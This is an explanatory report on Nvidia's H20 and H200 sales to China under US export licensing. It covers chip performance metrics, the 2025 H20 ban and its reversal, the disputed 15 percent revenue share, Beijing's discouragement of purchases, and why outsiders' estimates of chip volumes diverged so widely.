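# Nvidia chip sales to China after licensed reopening: how many chips moved, and how well outsiders could tell

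## The chips, the licenses and the stages at which a shipment can be counted

The H20 and the H200 are data center chips from the American company Nvidia, the leading supplier of hardware for artificial intelligence. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022. It imposed a license requirement on the H20 in April 2025, later agreed to license it, and in January 2026 opened the more powerful H200 to licensed sale. The Chinese government discouraged or blocked purchases by Chinese companies. Published figures for the resulting trade differ widely, partly because some cover chips that the US government has allowed, others chips that buyers have asked for, and others chips that Nvidia has delivered.

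### Why the number of chips matters

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs many multiplications and additions at once. An AI model consists largely of stored numbers, called weights, and most of the work of using or improving the model is multiplying and adding them. Developers need accelerators for training, in which they adjust the weights until the model performs well, and for inference, in which the finished model answers queries.

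Training and inference both require many chips. For training, developers link thousands of accelerators and run them together for long periods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) estimates that the computing power used in a leading training run has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018, doubling about every six months. For inference, a larger stock of chips lets a company serve more users or use more computation on each answer. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reports that by June 2025 the American company xAI had 150,000 H100s (the H200's predecessor), 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer chips in its Colossus fleet. It also found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H20 and H200. Both think tanks oppose selling the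 H200 to China, but the chip specifications they rely on match those from hardware makers.

### The H20 and the H200 compared

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under US export limits by cutting its arithmetic speed far more than its memory. The H20 figures below come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, and the H200 figures come from the server maker Lenovo's technical guide at Lenovo Press. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second.

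| | H20 | H200 | H20 as share of H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 15% |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 68% |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 83% |

Nvidia lists the H200's speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, twice the figure above. The higher number applies only when the chip can skip zeros that occur in a fixed pattern, a feature known as sparsity. Like for like, the H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20, which is rated at 296. Using the sparsity figure for the H200 alone would give a misleading ratio of 13.

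How much worse the H20 is depends on the job. Arithmetic speed usually limits training, so the H20 is a weak chip for that. Memory bandwidth usually limits inference, because a language model produces text piece by piece and the chip must read the weights from memory again for each piece. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* rates the H20 about 20 percent faster at inference than the H100, a chip that the United States had already banned from sale to China. This is plausible because the H20 has more memory bandwidth, at 4.0 terabytes per second. The H100 has about 3.4, judging by the H200, which has about 40 percent more than the H100.

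### Total processing performance and H100-equivalents

US export rules rank chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025); the bureau (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that grants export licenses. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

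MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the factor of 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their results. If it works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest result. Speeds that depend on sparsity are excluded.

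Since manufacturers already count each step as two operations, the calculation reduces to advertised speed times bit length:

- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Each chip runs half as fast at 16 bits, but the numbers are twice as long, so its score stays the same. The investment research firm Bernstein also gives the H200 a score of 15,832, in a report cited by the South China Morning Post.

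These scores explain why the H20 is both large and slow. The strictest control applies to data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and a less strict one starts at 2,400. The H20's score of 2,368 is just under the lower threshold. The rules also limit performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits, for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. A chip with the H20's score avoids these limits only if its circuits cover more than 740 square millimeters. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The Institute for Progress says it is almost ten times the thresholds, which is correct only for the one at 1,600.

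TPP is an imperfect measure of a chip's usefulness because it leaves out memory bandwidth, the H20's strong point. It can also give the same score to a chip that calculates quickly with short numbers and one that calculates more slowly with long numbers. The Institute for Progress points out that this can mislead when the chips come from different generations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, officials privately told chip companies in April 2025 of a new limit on memory bandwidth, but the limit was still not in the published regulations that December. The January 2026 rule on the H200 sets published ceilings on both TPP and memory bandwidth.

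To add up different chips, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same arithmetic speed. An H200 counts as 1, because it differs from the H100 only in memory, and an H20 counts as 0.15. A shipment of 100,000 H20s is therefore about 15,000 H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI of more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide in January 2026. The unit suits questions about training, but it badly undervalues the H20 for inference.

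### Export licenses and the two positions of Hong Kong

An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer. The United States requires one to export chips above the 4,800 line to any destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refuses applications that fall under a "presumption of denial" and weighs each application on its merits under "case-by-case review". Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, though these sales still require a license.

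Licenses for these chips specify a quantity. The US regulations, as the legal reference site CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, require an applicant to submit a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and BIS will "generally limit the licensed quantity" to the number on it. The purchase order may be conditional on approval of the license, so a large order may show only what a buyer would take if both governments agreed, and a large license may show only the same thing. A license also does not oblige anyone to buy or deliver.

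Hong Kong complicates the question of when a chip has reached China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) ended the city's separate treatment under US export controls after Beijing imposed a national security law there. An exporter now needs the same license for Hong Kong as for Shanghai. But the city still runs its own customs system, as the rule acknowledges, and US export filings may still list Hong Kong as the destination. A chip in a Hong Kong warehouse is therefore in China under US export controls but has not yet arrived under mainland customs rules. Moving it to the mainland requires import permission from Beijing in addition to the US license.

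### Five counts of the same order

A chip on its way from Nvidia to a Chinese data center can be counted in five totals. A hypothetical order shows how much those totals can differ.

Suppose a Chinese cloud company signs a purchase order for 50,000 H200s in January, conditional on a license. BIS approves 40,000 in March. By the end of July, Nvidia has delivered 24,000 to the company's agent in Hong Kong and recorded the revenue. Beijing then grants import permission for 10,000, and mainland customs clears them in September. In November, 6,000 are running, while the other 4,000 wait for servers, cabling and electricity.

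| Count | What it measures | Invented order, end of November | Who knows the figure first-hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed volume | Chips that US licenses allow to be sold | 40,000 | BIS and the license applicant |
| Ordered volume | Chips that buyers have asked for | 50,000 | The buyer and Nvidia |
| Shipped volume | Chips that Nvidia has delivered to licensed customers and counted as revenue | 24,000 | Nvidia |
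| Landed volume | Chips that Chinese customs has admitted to the mainland | 10,000 | Chinese customs and the importer |
| Installed volume | Chips running in data centers | 6,000 | The data center's operator |

A newspaper could truthfully report any of these numbers as the size of the deal, though the largest is more than eight times the smallest. The numbers also depend on the date. In August, 24,000 chips from the same order would have shipped but none would have landed, so an American official could have said that sales were under way and a Chinese official that no chips had come in.

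The counts do not necessarily shrink from one stage to the next. If the buyer cancels half its order after the license arrives, the licensed volume will exceed the ordered volume. Chips that the buyer runs in a Hong Kong data center are installed without landing on the mainland. Smuggled chips may be running in a Chinese data center without appearing in any license or customs record. So even an exact count at one stage does not set a reliable minimum or maximum for the count at another.

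Analysts switch between these counts, sometimes without saying so. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress warned of the "pending export" of more than 1.3 million H20s, a figure derived from $16 billion of Chinese orders. Shortly after publication, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had restricted H20 exports, which made the figure a poor guide to how many chips China would receive. The institute's later report estimates the number of Hopper chips "installed" worldwide by the end of 2025, including about 1.46 million H20s, but it builds the H20 total from production and sales figures, so a chip in a warehouse would count as installed. This hardly affects a rough comparison of world stocks, but it matters a great deal for establishing whether particular chips ever left the warehouse.

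### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its sales in dollars, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that chip companies do not consistently disclose how many units they sell. Outsiders therefore estimate the shipped volume with a simple division:

number of chips = revenue from the chip ÷ average price per chip

The Institute for Progress estimated the number of H20 chips sold over two quarters of 2025 by dividing sales of $5.25 billion by a price of $11,500 per chip, which gives about 460,000. Either the sales figure or the price could be wrong.

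Price is the more obvious weakness. Most AI chips have no single list price, so Epoch AI, according to its notes on chip costs, estimates prices from reported transactions, executives' remarks and the value of known orders. When these give only a range, it uses a geometric mean. Any percentage error in the price causes almost the same percentage error in the count, so modest differences in the assumed price can change the result by tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI's two reports imply different prices for the H20. One implies about $12,300 per chip, based on $16 billion for 1.3 million chips. The other implies $11,500, at which $16 billion would buy 1.39 million.

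Customers also do not always buy bare chips. The H20 and the H200 are both sold in servers that hold eight of them, along with ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. Epoch AI's prices cover only the accelerator card or module. If a hypothetical server cost $300,000 and its eight accelerators accounted for $240,000 of that, or $30,000 each, dividing the full price by $30,000 would give ten chips instead of eight, an overcount of 25 percent. An analyst who knows the revenue but not in what form Nvidia sold the chips cannot correct for this.

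The revenue figure may also cover too much, because a company's sales to China can include several kinds of chips, networking equipment and graphics cards for games. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue among products partly from remarks that accompany its earnings, and describes the results as estimates "often with significant uncertainty". An error in this division distorts an estimate of computing power more than a count of chips, because counting an H200 as an H20 leaves 85 percent of its arithmetic speed out of the total.

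Customs data can also be used to estimate the same number, but they have a similar flaw. The law-firm analysis in EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* lists the US tariff headings that cover advanced AI chips and the machines that contain them: 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. These headings cover computers, computer units and computer parts in general. To tax only certain AI chips in January 2026, the United States had to add limits on TPP and memory bandwidth to the headings. Trade statistics do not apply these limits, so a month's total under the three headings can mix H200s with office servers and spare parts.

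## The April 2025 H20 ban

On April 9, 2025, US officials told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. In practice, this requirement was a ban, because the government issued no licenses until July (Fortune, 2025). The ban led Nvidia to publish figures for H20 sales, which it had usually reported only as part of much larger totals.

### How the requirement became public

Nvidia made the requirement public six days later in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a short notice to investors signed on April 15. According to the filing, the requirement covered China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and the other countries under US arms embargoes. It also covered companies based in those countries, or with an ultimate parent there, wherever they took delivery. On April 14 officials had added that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future".

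The Commerce Department confirmed the new requirement the same day. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) quotes a spokesperson answering a question about Nvidia's and AMD's filings. The requirement also applied to AMD's MI308 chip, and AMD expected charges of up to $800 million. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025) also attributes news of the requirement to the two chipmakers.

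The H20's total processing performance was just low enough to escape the earlier rules, so officials turned to memory bandwidth and the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, called interconnect bandwidth. Any chip that matched the H20 on either measure, or on a combination of the two, now needed a license. Nvidia's notice gave no numerical limits, but Intel gave some to its Chinese clients, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Reuters' *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*. A chip needed a license if it reached 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 of input-output bandwidth, or 1,700 for the two together. The H20's memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the first limit.

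Officials told Nvidia they were worried that H20s could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Both kinds of bandwidth matter in a supercomputer, because a large group of slow chips can do the work of a smaller group of fast ones only if data moves quickly enough between them. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* carried an outside group's allegation that Tencent had already put H20s into a site for training a large model, which the group said very probably violated existing limits on supercomputers.

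Nvidia could not easily design around the new limits, because bandwidth was the H20's main attraction. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in May that the company could not scale back its Hopper chips any further to comply.

### What Nvidia told investors

The April notice contained one financial figure, an expected charge of up to $5.5 billion. Such a charge is a cost that a company records when goods it holds, or has committed to buy, lose value. Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.538 billion on May 28, with its results for the quarter that ended on April 27. The charge was smaller than expected because the company had found other uses for some of the materials.

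The release also reported that Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s during the quarter, had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter. In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress added that the $4.6 billion all came from sales before April 9 and that the government had allowed no grace period for selling existing stock. The sales therefore took place in a little over ten weeks, from January 27 to April 8.

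The $4.6 billion figure is more reliable than the $2.5 billion and $8 billion figures because it is recorded revenue, while the other two are for sales that never happened. Kress described the $8 billion as orders that Nvidia "had planned" for the quarter, so it may include some that customers had yet to place. Nvidia was also arguing against the controls at the time, which gave it a reason to show that they were expensive.

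Outsiders had not estimated these amounts well. Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, said on the call that $8 billion was roughly $3 billion more than most people had expected. In April, according to TrendForce, Bloomberg had inferred from the $5.5 billion charge that Nvidia might lose $14 billion to $18 billion of revenue a year. Nvidia itself said it would lose $10.5 billion by late July alone. Part of the gap may be because customers had brought their orders forward, which would make those months a poor guide to a full year.

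### From dollars to chips

Dividing these amounts by the H20's price gives the number of chips. The Financial Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times (2024), put that price at $12,000 to $13,000 in July 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a range of $10,000 to $13,000. The table uses three prices from these ranges.

| H20 revenue | Amount | Chips at $13,000 | Chips at $12,000 | Chips at $10,000 |
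|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold, January 27 to April 8 | $4.6 billion | 354,000 | 383,000 | 460,000 |
| Blocked, rest of the quarter | $2.5 billion | 192,000 | 208,000 | 250,000 |
| Lost, following quarter (forecast) | $8.0 billion | 615,000 | 667,000 | 800,000 |

Nvidia thus shipped about 380,000 H20 chips before the cutoff (range roughly 350,000 to 460,000), equivalent to only about 57,000 H100s.

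The true number could be somewhat lower if Nvidia sold some of the chips in complete servers, because the total would then include other parts. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that complete servers brought in about a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue, which would mean that parts other than the accelerators made up less than a tenth of that revenue. If H20 sales followed the same pattern, the count would fall by less than 10 percent, a smaller effect than the uncertainty about price has.

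The $4.5 billion charge is a much worse basis for counting chips. Nvidia values its inventory at what it cost to make, and the charge also covers materials and purchase commitments. Without the charge, Nvidia's gross margin would have been 71.3 percent, so a typical product sold for $12,000 would have cost about $3,400 to make. Dividing the charge by that cost gives 1.3 million chips, while dividing it by the selling price gives 380,000.

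A later report falls between the two. In July 2025 unnamed sources told Reuters that Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock, according to Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025). At $3,400 each, those chips would account for $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion of the charge and leave more than $2 billion for materials and commitments. That is plausible, though the H20's margin may have differed from the company's average. In June, supply chain experts told Fortune (2025) they suspected Nvidia would have to discard the stock, but the company sold some of it outside China within months.

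### Deliveries in 2024

There is no comparable disclosure for 2024, and the usual estimate is about 1 million H20s. Business Day attributes that figure to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the market researcher TrendForce (2025) gives it as its own estimate. Analysts cited in Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* also put the total at about 1 million, worth more than $12 billion.

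The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the later ones may have repeated the forecast in the Financial Times article of July 2024. That article, published when half the year's deliveries were still to come, forecast more than $12 billion in H20 sales at $12,000 to $13,000 each, which implied roughly 1 million chips.

Nvidia's reported revenue allows two rough checks on the number of H20s sold. The company took in $17.11 billion from China and Hong Kong in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*. Even if all of that came from H20s at $12,000 each, it would amount to only about 1.4 million chips, and the total also includes gaming cards and other products. Epoch AI assumes that the H20 brought in about 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware,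 which was $102.3 billion that year. At Epoch AI's average price of $12,200, this gives about 1.1 million chips. But Epoch AI bases the 13 percent partly on China's share of Nvidia's whole revenue, so the two checks are not fully independent.

One million is therefore a reasonable figure for 2024, but it could easily be off by a few hundred thousand. Epoch AI notes that the 90 percent confidence intervals around most of its chip estimates span a factor of about two. Adding early 2025 sales brings the total shipped before the ban to about 1.4 million. The Institute for Progress's estimate of 1.46 million H20s by the end of 2025 offers little independent support, because subtracting the 460,000 chips it counts for 2025 leaves exactly 1 million.

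### Buying ahead of the ban

Chinese companies had expected the restriction. Reuters reported in January 2025 that US officials were considering one, and in March the Chinese server maker H3C warned of an H20 shortage. On April 2, a week before officials contacted Nvidia, Liu reported in The Information's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in three months. The figure came from two people with direct knowledge, according to MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips in First 3 Months* (2025).

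Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the three companies began preparing in 2024 and asked Nvidia for about 1 million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. One source valued these orders at more than $12 billion and said that several billion dollars' worth had shipped before the ban. The orders probably overlap with The Information's $16 billion, so adding the two figures could count some orders twice.

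Nvidia's disclosures provide a check on these anonymous accounts. The H20s it sold, those it could not ship and those it expected to sell in the following quarter total $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion in the press reports, and Kress mentioned further orders for later periods. The match is approximate, because customers may have placed some of the orders in 2024 and the forecast may include orders they had not yet placed. It is still close enough to make the press reports credible as a measure of how much customers ordered.

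Nvidia's $4.6 billion of sales equals about 29 percent of the reported orders, so it never delivered most of the chips that customers tried to stockpile. Tom's Hardware nevertheless wrote in its headline that "purchases" had risen four to six times. Nvidia's total revenue from China and Hong Kong was $5.5 billion in the quarter, compared with a quarterly average of $4.3 billion in the previous fiscal year. Even with the blocked $2.5 billion added, revenue would have been less than double that average.

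The rush nearly doubled the rate of deliveries for ten weeks. Nvidia shipped about 5,300 H20s a day between late January and April 8, at $12,000 each, compared with about 2,700 a day in 2024 if it delivered 1 million that year. Chinese buyers were still far short of the year's supply they had sought.

### Why the ban made sales visible

Nvidia has little reason to publish H20 sales separately in an ordinary quarter. It includes them in its data center computing revenue, which was $34.2 billion in the quarter of the ban. The H20 accounted for about 13 percent of that, but an outsider who knew only the total would have had to guess the share.

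The ban changed this by causing a sudden loss that was large even for Nvidia. Accounting rules require a company to write down inventory when it no longer expects to recover the cost, and securities rules require it to explain events that materially affect its results. The charge cut Nvidia's gross margin from 73.0 percent in the previous quarter to 60.5 percent, and without an explanation investors might have taken the drop for a sign of trouble in the main business. They would also interpret the $45 billion forecast for the next quarter differently once they knew it left out $8 billion of H20 sales.

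A successful licensed sale creates no such loss to explain, and a small sale may not be visible in the total. The public also didn't learn the dollar value of Nvidia's H20 sales until seven weeks after the last of them, and it has never received an official count of the chips.

### What the filings leave out

Nvidia's accounts do not identify the H20 buyers. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), the full report for the quarter, lists two large direct customers only as A and B, with 16 and 14 percent of revenue. Each bought more than Nvidia's entire revenue from customers billed in China and Hong Kong, so neither can have been billed only there. Companies must disclose any customer that provides at least 10 percent of revenue, which was $4.4 billion that quarter. A customer that bought only H20s would have had to buy almost all of those sold to reach that level.

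Even a list of direct customers might not include the companies that use the chips. Nvidia sells to server makers and distributors as well as to final users, and H3C, Inspur, Lenovo and xFusion all build servers with its chips in China. Outsiders could not tell from a sale to one of them whether the chips went to ByteDance, to Tencent or into the server maker's own stock.

The filing also leaves unclear where the chips went. Nvidia assigns revenue by the customer's billing address, combines Hong Kong with the mainland, and warns that chips may go somewhere else. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for $9.0 billion in revenue, and Nvidia says more than 99 percent of the "controlled" computing hardware in that total was for orders from US-based customers. But it defines that category by the older performance thresholds, which the H20 was designed to stay below, so the figure does not rule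 out H20 orders from Chinese companies billed through Singapore.

The filings also don't show how many H20s reached mainland China or how many were installed. ByteDance and Alibaba both run data centers outside China, as Nikkei Asia notes, so some of the H20s they bought may never have entered the mainland. Others may still have been in a server factory when the ban began. Nvidia had delivered an estimated 1.4 million H20s by then, but Chinese companies could have had far fewer in operation.

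## The H20 reopening and the 15 percent revenue share

The US government reversed the H20 ban after three months. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia wrote in a blog post on July 14, 2025, that it was applying for licenses to sell the H20 in China again, that the government had assured it of approval, and that it hoped to start deliveries soon. By February 2026, it had sold only about 5,000 H20s under those licenses.

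### From the assurance to the licenses

After the reversal, the H20 still needed a license, but officials were now willing to grant one. The public learned of the change from Nvidia, as it had with the ban in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told CNBC that the decision was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. He also said the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology while buying only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, a remark that reportedly caused trouble in Beijing.

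Chief financial officer Colette Kress said on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on August 27 that the government had begun reviewing license applications in late July and that "a select number" of Chinese customers had received licenses in the past few weeks. Nvidia had not yet shipped any chips under those licenses, six weeks after the announcement.

The licensed volume is unknown. Nvidia's filings mention licenses for "certain H20 products to certain China-based customers" but give no quantities or customer names, and BIS does not publish individual licenses.

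### How the 15 percent share was meant to work

On August 10 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China in return for export licenses. President Trump confirmed the arrangement the next day. He said he had asked for 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down.

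The share applied to revenue, not profit, so the government would have received $1,800 from an H20 sold for $12,000. Nvidia would still have kept about $6,800 if the chip cost about $3,400 to make, as the company's average margin suggests. Kress said on the August call that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased. The government's share of those sales would have been $300 million to $750 million.

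No regulation set these terms during 2025. Kress told investors that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent but had published no rule requiring it. Nvidia repeated this in its November quarterly report, by which time the expectation had become "15% or more" of revenue from licensed sales of its products in general. Without a rule, outsiders could not tell when a payment would be due, which account would receive it, or what would happen to a company that did not pay. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said in August that the Commerce Department was still working out the mechanics and the legality.

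### The legal objections

The most direct objection to the revenue share is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS grants licenses, forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with "the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that several former officials cited this passage. One of them, Thea Kendler, who had run export administration at the Commerce Department, called the legal authority for the payments "murky" even if they were side deals outside the licensing process.

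A broader problem is that the revenue share may violate the Constitution's Export Clause, which forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court allows the government to charge exporters a user fee, but the Cato Institute notes that such a fee has to pay for a service the government supplies. The 15 percent share does not look like such a fee. At $12,000 per chip, it would be $1.8 million for 1,000 chips and $18 million for 10,000, though reviewing the larger application probably costs BIS little more.

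In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, the lawyer Vivian Dong (2026) adds that only Congress may impose taxes, and argues that a payment meant to raise money for the Treasury is a tax whatever officials call it. She says the government's best defense under the Export Clause is that the H20 is made in Taiwan and shipped from abroad, because some court decisions suggest that the clause covers only goods leaving the United States. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

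That defense does not help with the ban on license fees, which applies wherever the chip is made. The government could try to get around the ban by arguing that the companies had volunteered the money in a separate bargain. But the payment was voluntary only if Nvidia could refuse it without losing its licenses, and Trump had presented it as a condition of his approval. Reason (2025) nonetheless said the deals "may technically pass legal scrutiny".

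In public, the administration mostly defended the policy rather than its legal basis. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the chips raised no national security concerns and called the arrangement a "beta test" that other industries might follow, according to Fortune (2025). Even if he was right about security, his argument would not answer either legal objection, because the Export Clause and the fee ban also apply to harmless goods. Members of Congress raised both objections in a letter that the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025) released in September. The later charge on the H200 does have a formal legal basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* explains that it is an import tariff combined with a licensing rule.

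A court could have ruled on the H20 arrangement only if someone had sued. The export control law exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review, though Dong argues that courts can still intervene when an agency violates a clear prohibition. She lists many possible plaintiffs, including Chinese chipmakers facing new competition, American cloud companies that might lose Chinese customers, and U.S. states that tax Nvidia's income. Most would have to show that the licensed sales or the payments had harmed them, which is hard when only a few thousand chips have been sold.

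Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, shared the doubts. He told lawmakers he had informed the administration that Nvidia would not pay, because he saw no legal basis for the demand, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026), which cites the broadcaster MS NOW. A few days earlier, Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had said that Teter considered the share illegal, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). Both reports may stem from the same congressional inquiry, so they may not be independent.

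Teter's account is hard to reconcile with the usual version, in which the two chipmakers agreed to pay. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, still says they agreed. Perhaps Huang accepted a percentage when talking with Trump, and the company's lawyers later declined to carry it out. Nvidia's 2025 filings are consistent with Teter's account, since they mention only officials' expectations, not a commitment by the company.

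### Beijing's campaign against the H20

The Chinese government began to resist the H20 before Nvidia had delivered any licensed chips. It took some steps openly, but those that most affected sales became public only through press reports.

| Date in 2025 | Step | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| July 31 | The Cyberspace Administration of China summons Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 | The regulator's announcement |
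| July 31 and August 5 | Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors | Nvidia's statements |
| August | Officials discourage companies from buying the H20 | Unnamed sources in Bloomberg and the Financial Times |
| Late August | Nvidia asks suppliers to stop work on the H20 | Unnamed sources in The Information and Reuters |
| October | Customs officers step up checks on Nvidia chips at major ports | Unnamed sources in the Financial Times |

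The cyberspace regulator told Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks, hidden features that would let an outsider control a chip or take data from it. It cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in advanced chips, and American experts who had said that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Lawmakers had proposed requiring location checks to curb smuggling. But a proposal for future chips is poor evidence about the H20, and the regulator published no technical findings.

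Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors. On August 5 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that no chip should have a kill switch, because hackers could exploit it. The denial also served Nvidia's interests in Washington, where the company opposed the tracking proposals.

The pressure on buyers came through informal guidance, not the summons, which did not forbid purchases. Bloomberg reported on August 12 that authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times later reported that several agencies had stepped up the pressure after senior officials took offense at Lutnick's remarks. Fortune (2025) also relayed accounts from both outlets that officials had pushed companies to halt purchases. The guidance left no public text, so outsiders could not check whether it was advice or an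 order, or whether it covered every buyer.

Outsiders could partly check the report about suppliers because Nvidia responded to it. The company did not deny the pause and said only that it constantly managed its supply chain to suit market conditions.

The customs checks came last, with the Financial Times reporting on October 10 that officers were making sure companies had stopped ordering the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product that Beijing had told companies to avoid. Nvidia's quarter ended about two weeks after that report, so the checks can explain little of the quarter's weak sales. The August guidance fits the timing much better, because it reached buyers just as the first licenses did.

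### What Nvidia sold

Nvidia's filings establish how much it shipped in these months, at least in dollars. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers based in China in the quarter that ended on July 27, 2025. H20 sales in the following quarter were about $50 million, Kress said in November on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) puts total sales under the August licenses at about $60 million.

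| H20 sales to China | Revenue | Chips at $13,000 | Chips at $12,000 | Chips at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 28 to July 27, 2025 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| July 28 to October 26, 2025 | $50 million | 3,800 | 4,200 | 5,000 |
| Total under the August licenses | $60 million | 4,600 | 5,000 | 6,000 |

About 4,000 H20s would fill about 500 eight-chip servers and match the arithmetic speed of only about 600 H100s. In the weeks before the April ban, Nvidia had shipped more than 4,000 H20s every day.

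In the quarter to July, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to an "unrestricted customer" outside China, or roughly 54,000 chips at $12,000 each. That customer bought about 13 times as many H20s as all of China did in the following quarter. Someone who saw only total H20 revenue for the summer could therefore have concluded that sales to China had resumed before the first licenses existed.

Nvidia's revenue from China would have misled an observer even more. Customers headquartered in mainland China and Hong Kong brought in $2.97 billion in the quarter to October. Dividing that by $12,000 per chip gives nearly 250,000 chips, about 60 times the true number, because less than 2 percent of the revenue came from the H20. Comparing that revenue with earlier quarters was also awkward because Nvidia had just switched from classifying customers by billing address to classifying them by headquarters.

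### Why licenses and orders were poor forecasts

In the summer of 2025, several figures seemed to indicate how many H20s would soon reach China. In July, unnamed sources told Reuters that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 new H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, in addition to the 600,000 to 700,000 in stock. The table compares these and other figures with the roughly 4,200 chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October, converting dollar figures at $12,000 per chip.

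| Figure available before the sales | Implied chips | Multiple of actual sales |
|---|---|---|
| H20s that three Chinese companies sought before the ban | 1,000,000 | 240 |
| Nvidia's reported H20 stock, July | 600,000–700,000 | 140–170 |
| H20 sales that Nvidia expected to lose in the quarter to July, $8 billion | 667,000 | 160 |
| Reported new order to TSMC, July | 300,000 | 70 |
| Sales that Kress called possible in the quarter to October, $2 billion to $5 billion | 167,000–417,000 | 40–100 |

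These figures measure different things, and the whole stock could not be expected to sell in three months. But even when Nvidia published its annual report, the total under the August licenses was only about 5,000 chips, less than 1 percent of the reported stock.

Even the most cautious forecast, $2 billion to $5 billion, which came closest to actual sales, was too high by a factor of at least 40. An error in price cannot account for that, because changing the H20 price within the range used here moves the chip count by only about a fifth. The forecasts failed because they were based on what Nvidia could supply or what buyers had once wanted, when sales had come to depend mainly on whether Beijing would let companies buy.

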